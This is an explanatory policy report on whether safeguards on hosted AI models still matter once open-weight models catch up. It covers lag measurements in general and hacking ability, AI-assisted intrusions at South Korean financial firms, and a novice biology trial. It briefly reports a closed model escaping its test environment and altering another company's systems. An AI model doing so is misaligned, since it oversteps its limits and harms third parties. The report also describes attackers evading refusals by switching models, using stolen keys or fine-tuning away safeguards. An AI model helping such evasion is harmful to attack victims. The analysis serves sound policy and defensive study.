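In the case of K3, the government can order a large American cloud company to end its contract with Moonshot and fine it for refusing. A smaller host may run K3 without a contract. Officials can still find that host because it advertises to customers, but it could use Harrell's argument that it merely received information. An engineering firm running K3 on its own machines has neither a contract nor customers, and officials may not know that it has the file. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

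The US administration has been cautious even with the tools that would work. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding the firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over claims of copying, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

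The US government has gone further with computing power. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that it issued rules in November restricting remote access to advanced American chips. To obey such rules, a cloud company needs to know who is renting its machines, though the government has never finalised the general customer checks it proposed in 2024.

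### Do lighter rules reward publication?

Under the reported programme, the US government expects a company with a closed model that is very good at hacking to let it test the model before release. This would not apply if the company published the weights instead, even though it could then no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to exempting open-weight models from review, using two Meta models as an example. The closed Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse the newer model from testing.

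The exemption alone is unlikely to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to publish a frontier model's weights, because they earn their money by selling access. It matters more to companies that release both hosted and downloadable models, such as Meta, and to those still deciding which to release.

A review can test an open-weight model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers defenders of the exemption, who say that testing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning, although a provider can then shut down the altered model.

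MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail. The US could enforce a ban against Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and MacCarthy expects that it would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them. The ban would probably deter many novices too, but it would do much less to stop a criminal who already had a copy or could get one from abroad. MacCarthy accepts that the US would need cooperation from other countries, especially China.

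The industry's reply is mainly about competition. Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open models widen access to AI and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Combs (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*, reports that Microsoft and IBM were among the 25 companies that signed it. Nvidia profits when more companies run their own models, because it sells the chips. The argument still applies to a start-up that can't afford a frontier provider's prices, and NTIA's report supports it by citing the needs of academic researchers. Testing would threaten these benefits much less than a ban would, although a long or expensive review could still be too much for a small developer.

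Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. Some courts have given open-source software constitutional protection, and several groups told NTIA that publishing weights deserves the same. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues there is no general right to distribute weights. Rules on hosting contracts are easier to defend because they regulate a business deal instead of publication. A compulsory test before release would be harder to defend than those rules but easier than direct limits on publication. The government would have a stronger case in court if developers only had to take the test and disclose the result than if they needed its permission to publish.

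## What hosted safeguards gain when open-weight models follow

When a provider refuses a request, the customer may be able to download another model that will answer it. The value of the refusal then depends on marginal risk, which is what a person can do with the provider's model beyond what other available tools already allow. Those tools include textbooks, search engines, older hosted models and open-weight models.

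If a classifier stops a criminal from getting an exploit from Fable 5.1 and no other model can write it, the criminal has to find a skilled person or give up. But the classifier delays the criminal by only an hour if a downloaded model can write the exploit in that time. Anthropic reasoned the same way when it argued that the Amazon researchers' technique had added little danger.

Marginal risk has to be judged separately for each ability. A new hosted model may be far better than open-weight models at attacking networks but no better at writing a convincing fraudulent email. Safeguards on the hosted model may then prevent a lot of harm from network attacks but do little to prevent fraud.

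### What remains after an open-weight model catches up

A simple formula shows what happens to a safeguard's value:

harm prevented = harm blocked × (1 − share who switch × usefulness of the substitute)

In a hypothetical example, a provider blocks attackers who would have done 80 units of harm with its model. Half of them switch to an open-weight model that is 30% as useful for their attacks and do 12 units of harm, so the safeguard prevents 68. Once an open-weight model is as useful as the hosted one, the attackers who switch do 40 units of harm, and the safeguard prevents only 40.

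If 90% of the attackers switch, the safeguard prevents about 58 units before the open-weight model catches up and only 8 after that. The lag determines how long the higher figure lasts, and the share of attackers who switch determines how much protection remains afterwards. The burden on honest customers stays the same unless the provider relaxes the safeguard.

The formula leaves out what a provider learns from monitoring. Anthropic could warn the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers used its servers, where it could see their activity. Providers lose this benefit too when attackers switch to open-weight models, but they keep it for attackers who stay, even if an open-weight model could have done the same work.

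### How long the lag is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models' general ability using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between the two releases.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It will keep growing daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

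The 64 days are more relevant for judging a safeguard, because during that time people could get Fable 5.1's general level of ability only from a hosted model. Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, still had no open-weight equal on December 3. The lag at release also varies widely. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

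Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed models in hacking ability than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on the Cyber ECI, the research group's index of cybersecurity ability. On the general version of the index, Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January.

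UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On the networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. The institute did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

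Open-weight models do not always lag further in hacking than in general ability, though. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That is a lag of about six months overall and about four months in hacking.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
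| Raschka | General ability of Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

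The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. If so, an index built from public tests would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka points out that AI companies may reach a score privately before they release a model, which would make the true lag longer.

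When an open-weight model catches up, it can also be much cheaper to use. One long run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. An attacker might therefore choose an open-weight model to save money, even if a hosted one would have carried out the request.

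### One simulated attack, from April to July

AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to complete the test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

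If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking, one should have matched Mythos Preview on this attack between early October and early November. Kimi K3 completed the attack much sooner. Its weights came out on July 27, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

However, K3 finished only one of its ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI found that it averaged 17 steps, close to the February model Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview. This put K3 five to six months behind in average progress. By that time, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

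Which measure is more useful depends on whether an attacker can fail and try again. If one attempt in ten succeeds, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. AISI's network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On a well-defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the staff. The testers also gave the models initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

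K3 did worse at writing exploits. On 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but recorded no verified successes on its hardest set of challenges.

GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, has since shown more of this ability. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Firefox's users had not yet received them. The two tests used different browsers and tasks, so they do not show how far GLM-5.3 is ahead of K3.

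### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

Attackers already use models from companies that publish weights. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial firms and stole customers' data. The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and published its findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

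The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China that has AI agents carry out penetration tests. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in Claude Code sessions.

The evidence for these models is fairly direct, since CrowdStrike found configuration files and session histories on servers the attacker had left open. But it comes from one company's investigation, and the role of Anthropic's own models is less clear. Several news reports describe the attacker asking Claude for help, such as finding places to sell the data. However, Claude Code can run on other companies' models, as it did here with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that it is unclear which model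 answered in the other sessions.

CrowdStrike is less sure about the attacker. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike has "moderate confidence" that the person speaks Chinese and wants money. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports that South Korean regulators have confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies that exposed the data of about 100,000 people, but CrowdStrike has not confirmed how many organisations this attacker breached.

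CrowdStrike thinks the attacker likely reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller rather than running it on a private machine. If so, whoever hosted the model could still have monitored and blocked the requests.

Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When Moon asked what AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers replied, "All of it." He also blamed the firms' poor security. The attacker got in through less protected systems, such as a loan inquiry service for brokers, rather than the banks' core systems. Better safeguards on hosted models might not have prevented the attack, but testing and fixing the less protected systems would have helped no matter which model the attacker used.

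State-linked groups have made similar choices. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence firms. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, but neither its report nor the press coverage cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

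*Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) documents another campaign, which targeted government and financial systems in four countries. The attackers seem to combine whatever tools suit them, so it would be misleading to count them as users of only hosted or only open-weight models.

### What AI adds for a novice in biology

Marginal risk is harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity, because researchers can't safely stage biological attacks the way they can stage attacks on a test network. Models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a person also needs practical skill to carry out a model's instructions.

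In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from AI models and compared how many completed a core set of tasks in dual-use biology. Both groups could use the internet, so the trial measured what AI added beyond that. The team registered its plan in advance, which kept it from choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results.

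About 5% of participants with AI completed the whole set, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than ten people completed the set in total, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

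The trial also used models from mid-2025. Given the measured lags, open-weight models had probably reached a similar general level by early 2026, so the result offers some reassurance about the models people could download then. It is much weaker evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, and weaker still about Fable 5.2. The trial does not show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills that most of the novices lacked.

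Safeguards on open-weight models may matter more as those models improve. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI.

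### Is the delay worth its cost?

People who want strict controls on hosted models argue that even a temporary advantage is valuable. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos Preview for 111 days before anyone could download a model that completed the same simulated attack even once. By the time open-weight models catch up, the best hosted models have usually advanced further, so safeguards still cover the newest abilities and attackers have to work with older models than defenders do.

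Critics of strict controls reply that they burden honest customers every day. A security engineer whose employer allows only Claude may lose hours to refusals, while a criminal can use DeepSeek instead. The Korean attacker apparently had little trouble finding models that would help. In June, Uren (2026) argued in the newsletter Seriously Risky Business that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. The criticism is most convincing for abilities already available in downloadable models, because refusals then mainly affect people who follow the rules. It's less convincing for the newest abilities, since K3 still had not matched Mythos Preview's reliability a month after Uren wrote.

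Others accept that open-weight models undo the hosted safeguards but conclude that developers should withhold the most capable weights or publish them later. A mistaken release cannot be undone, while an unnecessary delay keeps a useful model from users for some months. Z.ai accepted a version of this reasoning when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

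One developer can't achieve much by withholding its weights, because the first to publish ends the delay for everyone. If Moonshot had never released K3.1 Pro, people could still have downloaded Ergo, which reached Fable 5's general level on December 1. Moonshot's restraint would have kept that level out of open-weight models for at most 27 more days, though it might have delayed Fable 5.1's higher level for longer. A substantial delay would need agreement among the leading developers in both China and the United States.

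Supporters of openness would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Open weights let a hospital or a small software project test its own defences privately and cheaply, without applying for access. Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after hosted models had blocked the work. Supporters can also cite the novice trial, and Meyers' point that the Korean attacks succeeded because of bad security. They would limit a release only on evidence that it enables more harm than existing tools do. But evidence from real attacks arrives after publication, when nobody can recall the weights. Testing the model before release, with its refusals removed, is a reasonable compromise if the developer is willing to cancel the release.

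### The facts behind the disagreement

Part of the dispute is about how long open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. A provider that expects seven months of protection has a much better reason to inconvenience honest customers than one that expects 64 days. The lag may differ between hacking and biology, and between completing an attack once and doing it reliably. Developers probably shorten it when they train open-weight models on hosted models' answers, and they would lengthen it by delaying open-weight releases.

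A long lag helps little if defenders don't use it. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, VulnCheck counted recorded fixes for fewer than 1% of Anthropic's reported findings. Most of the measured lags are shorter than seven months. The count does not show how serious the fixed flaws were, and even a few fixes in widely used software could protect many people. But the low count gives critics good reason to doubt that a few extra months of finding flaws will help much.

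Attackers, by contrast, move quickly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that, for flaws with a published demonstration exploit, 88% of the exploitation the company observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. Epoch AI's Firefox test suggests that a published fix can also help attackers if users have to wait for the update. To use the lag well, defenders therefore have to get fixes installed as well as written.

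The number of attackers who switch models is the hardest fact to establish. Anthropic's bans pushed some users towards other models, but criminals also kept using stolen keys to reach Claude, which suggests that they still valued it over free substitutes. A provider usually can't see where a banned user goes. Investigators can learn which model an attacker used if the attacker leaves session records on an open server, as in South Korea, but this misses more careful attackers.

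Even good records would not show why an attacker chose DeepSeek. Price, language, regional restrictions and familiarity could matter as much as Claude's refusals. Researchers could learn more by comparing the models found in attacks before and after a provider tightened its safeguards. They could also study novices, who may give up after a refusal, separately from professional criminals, who have more reason to try another model.
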